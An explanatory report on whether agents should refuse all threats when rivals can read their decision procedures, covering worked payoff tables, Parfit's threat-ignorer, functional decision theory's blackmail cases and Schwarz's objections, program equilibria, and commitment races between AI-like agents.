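# Refusing all threats when rivals can read your decision procedure

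## What is a refusal policy, and what does it mean for rivals to know it?

A refusal policy is a fixed rule of never meeting a demand backed by a threat, whatever the consequences of refusing in a particular case. A government that announces it will never pay ransoms has declared such a policy, and so has a company that tells its staff never to pay hackers who lock its files. The usual argument for the rule is that people make threats to get their demands met, so someone who knows that you always refuse has nothing to gain by threatening you. In this report, the threatener is the party that makes the demand, and the target is the party that receives it.

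The subject belongs to decision theory, which asks what makes a choice rational, and to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that game theorists developed most of their standard concepts without assuming that players could read one another's decision procedures. The case for refusal assumes that rivals have some of this knowledge, since the policy can't deter a threatener who doesn't know about it. But a rival who knows the policy can also commit itself before the target can choose, word its demand so that the policy doesn't apply, or punish the target for having the policy.

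### A game with numbers

Suppose a threatener can demand 10 from a target and can also damage the target. If the threatener does the damage, the target loses 90 and the threatener loses 5, because doing it takes effort and risks arrest.

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener does the damage | −90 | −5 |
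| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener drops it | 0 | 0 |

Daniel Ellsberg used the same sequence of moves in a 1959 lecture on the logic of ultimatums, later published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968). The victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts or punishes. He observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off.

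Once the target has refused, the threatener can do the damage and lose 5, or drop the matter and lose nothing. Doing the damage will not bring the 10 back, so the threatener's best response, meaning the choice that leaves a player best off given what the other side does, is to drop the matter. A target who works this out refuses and loses nothing. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller counts a threat as credible only if, among rational players, carrying it out looks like the threatener's best response to a refusal, so this threat is not credible.

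Commitment changes the result. A commitment is a choice of future behaviour that the agent will not revise when the occasion comes. Suppose the threatener has set up a machine to do the damage unless the money arrives, and the target knows this. The target now loses 10 if it pays and 90 if it refuses, so the best thing to do *on the occasion* is to pay, and the threatener gains 10. Under a refusal policy, the target takes the loss of 90 instead, and anyone who defends the policy has to explain why it should.

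The threatener doesn't need a perfect commitment. If the target puts the probability of the damage at *p*, it loses 90*p* on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so paying is better when *p* exceeds one ninth. Ellsberg lists four ways for a threatener to make a threat plausible enough: bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (or, as he says of Hitler, be irrational). For example, the threatener could deposit 6 with a third party and lose the deposit if it backs down. Since it loses only 5 in the table by doing the damage, the threat becomes credible without any machine.

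A threat also has no force if the target expects to be punished whether or not it complies. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2018) centres his account of deterrence between states on this point. He argues that the force of a threat depends on the probability of punishment after bad behaviour *minus* the probability of punishment after good behaviour. Let *q* be the chance that the threatener does the damage even after payment. Then paying beats refusing only if *p* − *q* is more than one ninth. A threatener who is certain to strike after a refusal, but whom the target expects to strike nine times in ten after payment as well, gets nothing. Myerson concludes that a party who deters by threats should want its conditional strategy to be as predictable as possible. So a committed threatener wants targets to know about its commitment,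 just as the refuser wants rivals to know its rule.

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the payoff structure of bargaining over gains from trade, since payment leaves both parties better off than the damage would. In this game, the target is better off by 80 and the threatener by 15. Any price below 90 would still leave the target better off than the damage, so a committed threatener could demand more than 10. The essay adds that the likeness ends there. Compared with no threat at all, the target loses 10 and only the threatener gains. Much of the disagreement over refusal comes from this choice of baseline. Someone advising the target after the threat has arrived compares paying with suffering the damage (−90), while someone choosing a policy in advance compares it with never being threatened (0).

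### Threats, warnings and policies

The threatener's loss of 5 makes this declaration a threat rather than a warning, a distinction the philosopher Derek Parfit drew in 1984. In a threat, one side declares that it will do something bad for *both* sides unless the other side meets a demand. In a warning, the declared act would be bad only for the other side. A landlord who says he will let the flat to a higher bidder unless the tenant pays more is giving a warning, because he would be happy to do it.

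If the threatener's payoff from doing the damage is +1 instead of −5, the game becomes a warning game. The sender then needs no commitment, because doing the damage is its best response to a refusal. A reputation for never paying doesn't protect the target, because the sender gains 1 from doing the damage even if the target would never have paid. The refusal policy therefore applies to threats but not warnings, although many real demands are hard to classify, especially when the sender can hide how much it would lose by doing the damage.

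Schiller distinguishes warnings from threats differently, though he takes his account to be in line with some of Parfit's remarks. For him, a warning gives someone information about the world, such as shouting to a person on a rope bridge that it will break, while a threat is an attempt to change the game the two are playing. Schiller counts a sadist who enjoys violence as a credible threatener, but on Parfit's definition the sadist is issuing a warning, because they lose nothing they care about by being violent. Parfit's definition is more useful for questions about refusal, since a refuser can only discourage people who would rather not carry out what they say.

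A policy can depend on what the other side does, as in "Pay or I do the damage". It can also depend on the other side's policy, as in "I threaten people who pay and leave the others alone". An unconditional policy doesn't depend on the other side's policy. Flat refusal is unconditional in this sense, even though it waits for a demand. A threatener with a conditional policy will check the target's policy first, leave a known refuser alone and get 0, while an unconditional threatener will threaten anyway, be refused, do the damage and lose 5.

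One party's policy can depend on another's, as in ordinary contracts. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a game-theoretic paper on such devices, gives the example of legal contracts in which each party commits to honouring the contract on condition that the other commits to honouring it too.

### How a rival can know the procedure

To adapt to a target's policy, a rival first has to learn something about the target's decision procedure, the rule or program that turns the target's information into choices. There are several ways to do this, and the rival learns quite different things from each.

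Most people, firms and states rely on reputation. Schiller uses it to explain why a threatener might carry out a threat at a loss, because later players will notice. With the numbers above, losing 5 once is worth it if it brings in one later payment of 10 that would not have come otherwise. Myerson adds that a reputation exists only in other people's opinion, so it depends on an audience that can tell whether an act matched the earlier promise or threat. A reputation is also a record of acts, and different rules can produce the same record. A target who has turned down five demands may have a refusal policy, or may have judged correctly that all five were bluffs. The difference matters when a threat is credible, but nobody can tell which explanation is right until such a threat arrives.

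A rival can predict what an agent will do without a record, by reasoning from what it knows about the agent, such as its interests and habits. The target did this when it worked backwards through the base game, comparing the threatener's payoffs of −5 and 0 and inferring that the threatener would back down. A prediction is only as good as its assumptions, and a player can deliberately undermine them by appearing irrational, as Ellsberg advised. Schiller cites Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", which was meant to make the North Vietnamese believe that Nixon might do anything to stop the war.

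If the decision procedure is a computer program, a rival can run it on an invented case and see what it does. Cooper and colleagues study players who do this to each other, but if A simulates B and B simulates A, the computation never ends. They build on an earlier program by Oesterheld that uses randomness to avoid this. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. Eventually one program in the chain cooperates without running another simulation, and the chain stops. Simulation has the advantage of working even on programs that nobody can interpret, such as a large neural network. However, the rival sees only the output in the cases it tries and gets no explanation of it.

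The rival can also read the procedure itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) starts from two examples: a company can read another's bylaws, and a program can read another's source code. Reading a procedure doesn't always reveal what it will do. The paper describes an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof, no longer than a set number of characters, that its opponent will defect. When the opponent is a program that always defects, the agent has that program's full source code. With a limit of 10 characters, no proof fits, so the agent cooperates and its opponent exploits it. With a limit of a billion, the agent finds the proof and defects.

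### Program games

Program games are the cleanest way to study mutual reading. Each player submits a program, which can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988, while Cooper and colleagues trace it to a 1984 paper by the economist Preston McAfee. The name and the formal treatment come from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

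His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two computer users each decide whether to open some of their disk space to the public. Each would rather they both open their space than neither does, but each does best by keeping their own closed while the other opens up. If both cooperate by opening their space, each gets 2. If both defect by keeping it closed, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each user gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary one-shot game both defect and get 1.

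Now suppose the users submit programs, and both submit this one: *if the other program is identical to this program, cooperate; otherwise defect.* The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each user gets 2. If one user submits a different program instead, the other user's program defects, and the user who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

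Cooper and colleagues stress that this equilibrium is fragile. Two programs that implement the same idea but are worded slightly differently will defect on each other. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither would gain by cooperating while the other defects. Tennenholtz proves that programs which punish deviators can sustain a far wider range of outcomes than mutual cooperation, including some that a refuser would not want.

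Critch and colleagues distinguish two levels in program games, the game that the programs play and the game that their designers play when they choose the programs. A refusal policy is a choice in the designers' game. When a threat arrives, the program just runs, and the 90 it may lose results from its designer's earlier choice.

### Two meanings of "stable"

At the designers' level, the base game reduces to four cases. Each cell lists the target's payoff first and the threatener's second. For now, neither side's policy depends on the other's.

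| | Never threaten | Threaten, and do the damage if refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Always pay** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **Always refuse** | 0, 0 | −90, −5 |

A policy can be called stable because *the agent has no reason to change it*, meaning that no other policy would give the agent more, given what rivals do. It can also be called stable because *rivals have no profitable answer to it*, meaning that nothing they do to the agent leaves them better off than leaving it alone. People easily confuse these meanings, but the right-hand column shows that a policy can meet one condition without the other. A target who always pays, facing a threatener who always threatens, has no reason to change, because it would lose another 80 by refusing. Yet its rival has an extremely profitable answer to that policy, which is to threaten. If the target refuses instead, the threatener loses 5 and has found no profitable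 answer, but the target loses 90 and would save 80 by giving in.

Refusal has both properties only in the bottom left cell, where nobody threatens. Even there, the target has only a weak reason to keep refusing if the threatener's policy is fixed, since a policy of paying would also get it 0. The reason is strong if the threatener reads the target's policy and acts on it, because a target that switches to paying will then receive a threat and lose 10.

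So the game has two equilibria that matter. Either the target refuses and the threatener adapts by making no threats, or the threatener makes threats and the target adapts by paying. Neither the payoffs nor the ability to read each other's policies determines which side adapts.

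## Does a known refusal keep threats away, and should it hold when one comes anyway?

The case for refusal is that a threatener who can foresee the answer threatens only targets it expects to pay. In the base game, a threatener committed to carrying out its threat gains 10 if the target pays and loses 5 if the target refuses.

A known refusal can deter threats even if the threatener has some doubt about the target's resolve. If the threatener thinks the target will pay with probability *r*, the threat is worth 10*r* − 5(1 − *r*) on average, which is positive only when *r* is above one third. A target with a one in four chance of giving in is therefore still not worth threatening. But this assumes that the threatener decides whether to threaten based on how it expects the target to respond, which an unconditional threatener doesn't do.

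### From Schelling's penalty to Parfit's threat-ignorer

A target doesn't need special resolve to refuse a threat if someone else makes paying expensive. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a heavy penalty for giving in to blackmailers can protect people from them, provided the penalty is certain. The online review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* highlights this point. Suppose a law fines anyone who pays a threatener 100, and the authorities always find out. Paying now costs the target 110 and refusing costs 90, so the target refuses out of self-interest. Any fine above 80 has this effect. If the authorities discover only half of all payments, the fine has to be above 160. While the law deters threats, it costs the target nothing, because threateners can work out that the target will refuse and stay away. If a threat comes anyway,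 the target loses 90, whereas without the law it could have settled for 10.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a target who changes himself instead. In a case he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a robber orders a man to open the safe where he keeps his gold, or see his children shot one by one. The man thinks that even if he opens it, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify the robber's car. So he swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. He begs the robber to kill the children he loves, and when the robber tortures him, he asks for more. The robber can no longer make him open the safe, and can only run.

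In his main argument about threats, which doesn't involve a drug, Parfit imagines people who are *transparent*, meaning they can't deceive one another, and *never self-denying*, meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for them. Among such people, anyone can gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. This is the committed threatener of the base game. He could demand the largest share of any joint project, or enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone, himself included.

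Parfit argues for becoming a "threat-ignorer", who always ignores threats even when he knows that this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, because the threat would fail and the threat-fulfiller would then have to carry it out at a loss to himself.

In an appendix, Parfit works out how each disposition's value depends on other people's dispositions. Ignoring threats gains a person nothing if there are no threat-fulfillers, and it gains most when everyone else is one. Even then, it only prevents a loss. A threat-fulfiller can rise above his starting point, but only while other people are still willing to give in. Once everyone ignores threats, his disposition to fulfill them is useless and slightly dangerous, since he might make a threat by mistake, and Parfit thinks he may do better to lose it. He should still ignore threats, though, because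 in a world of threat-fulfillers, all of them can exploit anyone who gives in. If the threat-fulfillers all gave up that disposition, ignoring threats would neither help nor harm him, leaving him with the same weak incentive that a refuser has in the base game when nobody threatens.

Parfit sees that the disposition is hard to prove because real people are only partly transparent. Refusing a small threat shows very little, since someone who would give in to a large one also has a reason to refuse small ones, to look like a threat-ignorer. He remarks that a threat-fulfiller should welcome infallible lie detectors, and a sincere threat-ignorer should too, for the same reason.

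### Functional decision theory and the blackmail letter

Parfit's threat-ignorer has to become a different sort of person. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, claim that a rational agent will refuse without such a change if it reasons correctly. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They contrast FDT with causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent picks the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT), under which it picks the act it would most like to learn it had taken.

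Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 if both work properly, although neither affects the other. A good predictor is like a second calculator, because it contains an accurate model of the agent's procedure. So when an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) imagines choosing differently, it imagines that the prediction was different too.

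Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the target $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target's behaviour perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts payment. The target then receives the blackmail letter.

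CDT and EDT agents both pay. The program is already running, so they compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows that they reason like this, so she blackmails them. Fiona, Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent, considers what follows from each output her decision procedure could give on receiving a blackmail letter. If the output is to pay, the blackmailer almost certainly writes to her, and Fiona loses $1,000. If the output is to refuse, the blackmailer almost certainly never writes. Fiona therefore refuses, and the blackmailer foresees this and leaves her alone.

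Much of this result comes from the set-up. The blackmailer starts the program only against people she expects to pay, so she is, by assumption, someone a refusal policy deters. A CDT agent would also see the advantage of refusing, and would pay in advance for a way to bind itself to refuse. Under FDT, Fiona doesn't need to bind herself, because she still decides to refuse with the letter in her hand.

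A blackmailer who foresees a refusal sends no letter, so the target never actually refuses. She can still predict the refusal because she is predicting what the target *would* do on receiving a letter, which has a definite answer even if she never sends one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) deals with puzzles of this kind by treating an accurate prediction as depending on the agent's decision rule and not on its decision.

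A harder question is whether the threatener has modelled this particular target. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a paper on a related puzzle about predictors, suggests that FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the agent's own thinking, and less clearly when the predictor relies on how earlier people behaved. For example, a gang might attack hospitals because hospitals have usually paid. The attack doesn't depend on what this hospital would decide, so the hospital can't reason as Fiona does unless it can assume that the earlier hospitals used much the same procedure and that its own choice is evidence about theirs. The paper leaves that possibility open.

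FDT and CDT agents sometimes agree about blackmail. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things holds: the house has no termites and she is going to pay, or it has termites and she is not. An EDT agent pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. On Parfit's definition the letter isn't a threat, since its sender does no damage. But the case shows that rivals can also extract money from an agent that pays for evidence of a good outcome as if paying helped to bring it about. To refuse such letters, an agent needs only a sensible view of what paying can achieve.

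### How accurate does the rival have to be?

Real rivals sometimes predict wrongly and threaten a target that will refuse. Let *p* now be the probability that the rival correctly predicts the target's response, whichever policy the target has. Suppose the rival threatens exactly when it predicts payment, and always carries out the threat if the target refuses.

A payer receives a threat whenever the rival is right, and so loses 10*p* on average. A refuser receives one only when the rival is wrong, and so loses 90(1 − *p*). Refusing is better when

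90(1 − *p*) < 10*p*,

which simplifies to *p* > 0.9. The rival has to be right more than nine times in ten. For any threat, the condition is

*p* > harm / (harm + demand).

With the harm fixed at 90, the required accuracy depends on how much the threatener asks for.

| Demand | Refusing is better if the rival's accuracy is above |
|---|---|
| 90 | 50% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 98.9% |

Refusing is therefore hardest to justify when the demand is small. The target saves only 1 each time its policy deters a demand for 1, but it still loses 90 each time the policy fails.

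In Yudkowsky and Soares's slightly different model, a payer always gets the letter, and the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses $900 on average, against $1,000 for a payer, so Fiona refuses, even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. The break-even error rate on these figures is 0.1%. They add that she pays if the error rate is "0.011%", but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.

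In the base game, their model gives a break-even error rate of one ninth, or about 11%, rather than the 10% from the formula above. The rates differ because the payer in their model never escapes a threat through the blackmailer's mistake. In both models, refusing is better if refusers receive threats less than one ninth as often as payers do. Rare threats are therefore no reason to refuse if payers are threatened just as rarely.

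An FDT agent refuses threats from rivals that predict it well enough and gives in to the others, so it doesn't have a refusal policy in the strict sense. A rival that reads its decision procedure will find that condition.

### Parfit's island

Even with an accurate rival, a threat will occasionally reach someone who is known to refuse. In Parfit's story about this, two people share a desert island, and both are transparent and never self-denying. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to explode it. The slave can't free himself by killing his master, because the bomb will go off unless the master regularly dials a secret number.

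But the slave can make himself a threat-ignorer, and since he is transparent, his master will know it. Threatening him would then be worse for the master, so the slavery ends. Parfit thinks this change is rational, since the slave takes a small risk for a large and almost certain benefit. Parfit also supposes that the slave can't become a threat-ignorer without coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats.

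Then, by bad luck, the master forgets for a moment that the freed slave has changed. He wants a coconut that the freed slave has just picked, and he repeats his old threat out of habit. The freed slave knows that the master always carries out his threats, but he refuses anyway, and the bomb kills them both.

Parfit concludes that it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer, but irrational for him to refuse the coconut. The refusal was disastrous for him and better for no one. Parfit won't call the man himself irrational, because the slave was acting on a belief that it had been rational to acquire. He calls this being "rationally irrational".

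He argues for the verdict by showing that a good reason to acquire a disposition doesn't always justify the acts it produces. The drugged man in the robbery is better off insane, and it would be foolish of him to sober up while the robber is in the house, but it still isn't rational to ask for more torture. Likewise, a useful belief can be false. A dying man might pay a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy, and the belief might do him good without being true. If rationality consists in doing what is best for oneself, ignoring threats isn't always rational, however useful it is to believe that it is. If rationality consists in something else, the usefulness of the belief is no evidence that it is true.

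This argument is hard to fault if rationality is a standard for judging single acts by their consequences. Parfit's opponents deny that it is.

### Can a rational plan require an irrational act?

David Gauthier held that if a plan is rational to adopt, the acts it requires are rational too. Philosophers argued about this in the 1980s with nuclear deterrence in mind. A country threatens to retaliate against a nuclear attack, the attack comes anyway, and retaliation would now do nobody any good. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) sorts the participants by whether they think carrying out the threat needs its own justification. Gregory Kavka and David Lewis treated making the threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions. Gauthier and Dworkin thought carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

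A refuser who has received a threat is in much the same position as the country after the attack. Both adopted a policy to influence someone else, that failed, and following the policy now only adds to the damage. Parfit notes that a threat-ignorer can count as a special kind of threat-fulfiller, one who has threatened to ignore other people's threats.

If Gauthier's principle is correct, the freed slave acts rationally when he keeps the coconut. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion and later revised his view. Gauthier revised it in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). According to MacIntosh (2013), Gauthier's 1984 theory counted both keeping an assurance of cooperation and carrying out a deterrent threat as rational, while his 1994 theory covered only assurances.

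The line belongs there because of how each case turns out for me. Suppose I assure you that I will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, you cooperate because of it, and I keep my word. I get 2, which is still better than the 1 I would have got if neither of us had trusted the other. But if I make a threat, it fails and I carry it out, I end up worse off than if I had never made it. The refuser on the island is also worse off, since he would have survived if he had never become a threat-ignorer. So Gauthier's later theory probably doesn't support refusing once the threat has come, and a refuser who wants Gauthier's support has to rely on the earlier view, which Gauthier gave up. MacIntosh rejects both versions. He argues that Gauthier's theories, properly applied, make neither assurances nor threats rational, and that the correct theory would make both rational.

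An FDT agent that has reason to adopt a policy of refusing also has reason to refuse when a threat arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether Fiona, with the letter in front of her, would want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. They answer that she wouldn't, because a procedure that switched on such occasions would be a tempting target and, by her estimate, would lose more overall. They say that, as far as they know, FDT is "reflectively stable" in fair problems, meaning that an agent using it wouldn't want to replace it.

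### Schwarz's criticism of FDT

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar position again, so refusing can't build a reputation. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who already has been, and he can't see how the agent's reason is relevant to that person.

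The accuracy condition makes the example less damaging than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakes fewer than about one refuser in a million for a payer. If the blackmailer is less accurate than that, Fiona pays. Schwarz's objection still applies when the blackmailer is nearly infallible. Almost no refuser gets the letter in that case, but one who does is ruined to save a dollar. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about this person from neutral premises.

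Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who use it do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on who is being compared. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay lose far less. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes all the people who were never threatened. The same choice of baseline came up in the base game. Schwarz agrees that the wider comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. It is the relevant comparison for choosing a policy before any threat arrives, and he concedes that purely selfish agents might do better with FDT in a world like ours. But he doesn't think it settles what someone who has already been threatened should do.

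He adds that even the engineer should hesitate, because someone might set out to punish agents for using FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming only that FDT does well in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They accept that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes its users, and admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. If a rival punishes a target in one situation because it would refuse threats in another, the problem isn't fair in their sense, so their results don't show that refusing will benefit the target.

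Schwarz's technical objection is that Fiona has to suppose something impossible. Her procedure is a fixed mathematical function that refuses, so to evaluate paying, she has to suppose that the function gives an output it doesn't give. This is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 doesn't equal 7336. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a supposition, so she needs a rule for deciding what else would change. Yudkowsky and Soares give no general rule and list finding one as an open problem. They reply that CDT has a similar difficulty. A deterministic agent can take only one action, so a CDT agent also has to imagine impossible actions when it compares its options.

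That reply answers anyone who objects in principle to imagining impossibilities, but it doesn't supply the missing rule. Schwarz also points out that philosophers understand suppositions about particular events much better than suppositions about what a function outputs everywhere. He asks why Fiona couldn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses, since such agents could exist and the supposition involves no false mathematics. This seems to be all she needs for refusal, because a blackmailer who has simulated her cares about what she does with letters, not about the theory behind it.

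The choice between these suppositions can matter in other cases too. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having children will make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same decision and used FDT. If FDT led people not to have children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So if he uses FDT, he has children and is miserable. But his father's decision, made long before his own, had already secured his existence. Schwarz argues that in this case FDT agents live much worse lives than CDT agents.

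Schwarz would also get the benefits of refusal by changing what the agent wants. In his version of the blackmail case, Donald can pay Stormy to keep a secret, or refuse and expose them both. If Donald is proud enough to prefer ruining her to submitting, refusing is his best choice even under CDT, and Stormy has no reason to approach him. In the base game, the loss of pride from giving in would have to exceed 80, as Schelling's fine did. Explaining a proud target's refusal raises no puzzle about rational plans or mathematical functions. But the target's preference must be sincere, and if a threat comes anyway, the target still suffers the full material loss of 90.

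### A procedure that reconsiders

Parfit and Gauthier could agree that the freed slave will keep his coconut, and disagree only about whether to call that rational. Their dispute starts to affect the outcome when a target's procedure includes a step for deciding what would be rational *now*. Consider a company whose rules forbid ransom payments but allow the board to review each case on its merits. If the directors judge as Parfit does, they will compare a loss of 10 with a loss of 90, and pay. A rival that reads the rules will notice the review, and one that can only run the procedure on an invented threat will see that it ends in payment. Either rival then knows that the company would pay, and makes the threat.

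If rivals can read the company's decision procedure, it can't deter them by announcing a refusal while privately planning to pay. Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that deterrence depends only on what the other side believes, so bluffing is generally promising. He names some exceptions, including defenders that lie poorly or decide collectively, and those facing a shrewd opponent who knows them well. A target with a readable procedure is at least as badly placed to bluff as any of these.

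To be safe from such a rival, the target has to ensure before the threat comes that it would still refuse after honestly reconsidering. A large enough fine for paying would do this, as would Donald's pride, the freed slave's belief that ignoring threats is always rational, or an FDT agent's way of reasoning, provided the rival predicts well enough. Some of these are less secure than others. A government can repeal a fine, and the slave might lose his belief on hearing a good argument just when he is threatened, since on Parfit's view the argument would be correct. Fiona doesn't have this weakness by her own standards, because she still thinks refusing is right after she receives the letter.

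The same reasoning applies to the threatener. If its procedure will reconsider after a refusal, it will back down, and a target that reads the procedure will know that the threat is a bluff. So the threatener also has a reason to commit in advance to carrying out the threat, in a way that the target's policy can't undo. Parfit noticed this possibility in his island example. He wrote that the slave could free himself by changing his dispositions only because his master had "foolishly" failed to threaten to ignore any such change.

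## Can the threatener commit first and refuse to look?

If the master on Parfit's island had bound himself to keep making threats no matter what his slave became, the slave would have gained nothing by becoming a threat-ignorer and would have done better to keep working.

A threatener who commits first can use the refuser's own argument. The refuser expects rivals to read its policy and give up, and the threatener can likewise expect targets to read its policy and give in. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes this point about bargaining in general. Someone who has committed to refusing high demands expects others to see this and ask for less. DiGiovanni answers that this reasoning "can just be turned on its head" by someone who has committed to a high demand. Both arguments assume that the other side will adapt.

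### The same game one level up

Suppose each side can choose whether to adapt to the other's policy. The target can refuse every threat, or it can read the threatener's policy first and give in only to threateners who threaten every target. The threatener can threaten every target and carry out the threat against any that refuse, or it can read the target's policy first and threaten only targets that would give in. Each cell of the table lists the target's payoff first.

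| | Threatener looks first | Threatener threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Target refuses regardless** | 0, 0 | −90, −5 |
| **Target looks first** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |

If both look, each policy's output depends on the other's. For that case, the table uses the convention that the threatener makes no threat.

The payoffs are the same as in the earlier table. Letting both sides look only changes the dispute from who gives in to who looks. There are again two equilibria, the top left cell, where the threatener makes no threat, and the bottom right, where the target sees that the threatener is unconditional and so pays.

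A threatener who doesn't look has to guess what share of targets will refuse no matter what. As before, a threat is worth making if the chance of payment is above one third, so threatening without looking is profitable unless at least two thirds of targets are refusers. If half are firm refusers, the threatener still makes an average of 2.5 per threat, and the refusers suffer the damage.

In the table, the target gets 0 from either policy against a threatener who looks. If the threatener threatens regardless, the target loses 10 by looking and 90 by refusing. Looking therefore *weakly dominates* refusing, meaning it never does worse and sometimes does better. The target should look if it sees any chance of meeting a threatener who threatens regardless.

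*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online post, ran into the same difficulty from the refuser's side. It claimed that superintelligent AIs (the "ASI" of the title) could protect themselves from threats by committing to refuse before they looked at anyone else. An update a few days later warned of a possibly fatal flaw. A refuser could add an exception to its policy and give in to threateners who had committed without knowing about the exception. This would spare it the damage from those threateners without attracting new ones, because the exception doesn't cover anyone whom it influenced. But if refusers have good reason to add the exception, a threatener that commits in ignorance succeeds after all.

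These results depend almost entirely on the payoffs when both sides look. Suppose a threatener who looks sees that the target pays anyone who threatens regardless, and so commits to doing the same. When both look, the target then loses 10 and the threatener gains 10. Refusing regardless now saves the target 10 against every threatener who looks, so looking no longer dominates it. For the threatener, looking now dominates threatening regardless, because it yields 0 rather than −5 against a target who refuses regardless, and 10 either way against a target who looks. The two equilibria stay the same. In this version, the target should refuse regardless as long as fewer than one threatener in nine is unconditional.

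The choice between the two versions depends on whether a target can tell a threatener that was always unconditional from one that became so after reading the target's decision procedure. A reader who replied to the 2025 post thought targets mostly can't. The reader argued that refusing punishes the earlier decision to become unconditional, whoever made it, and that if ordinary threateners start to disguise their origins, targets will learn to suspect everyone who claims to have been committed all along. That seems right where histories are easy to fake, but a target that can check them still has a reason to make the exception.

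### Commitment races

The table leaves open who gets to choose first. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on risks from advanced AI, argues that this can set off a race to commit. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and so don't care whether someone maliciously created the options they now face. Such agents are "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. They are also "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is worth more. When two of them meet, the one that commits first largely controls what the other does. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided that the other driver can still steer.

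In Kokotajlo's sense, the agent that commits first is the one that had learned less about the other when it chose, even if it chose later. If the target works out on Monday what the threatener will do and bases its own policy on that, a threatener that commits on Friday knowing nothing about the target is still first. An agent can therefore end up worse off because it knows more.

Philosophers had already examined the mistake of acting as if you were first when you aren't. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, discusses the rule of judging each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent foresaw it and responded. Two drivers who both follow this rule in Chicken drive straight on and crash. Gibbard traces the rule's appeal to an ambiguity, which also affects the sentence "If I refuse, the threatener expects me to refuse." That sentence may be right as a claim about evidence,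 because what I will do is evidence of what a threatener who understands me expects. But it doesn't follow that if I *were* to refuse, the threatener *would have* expected it.

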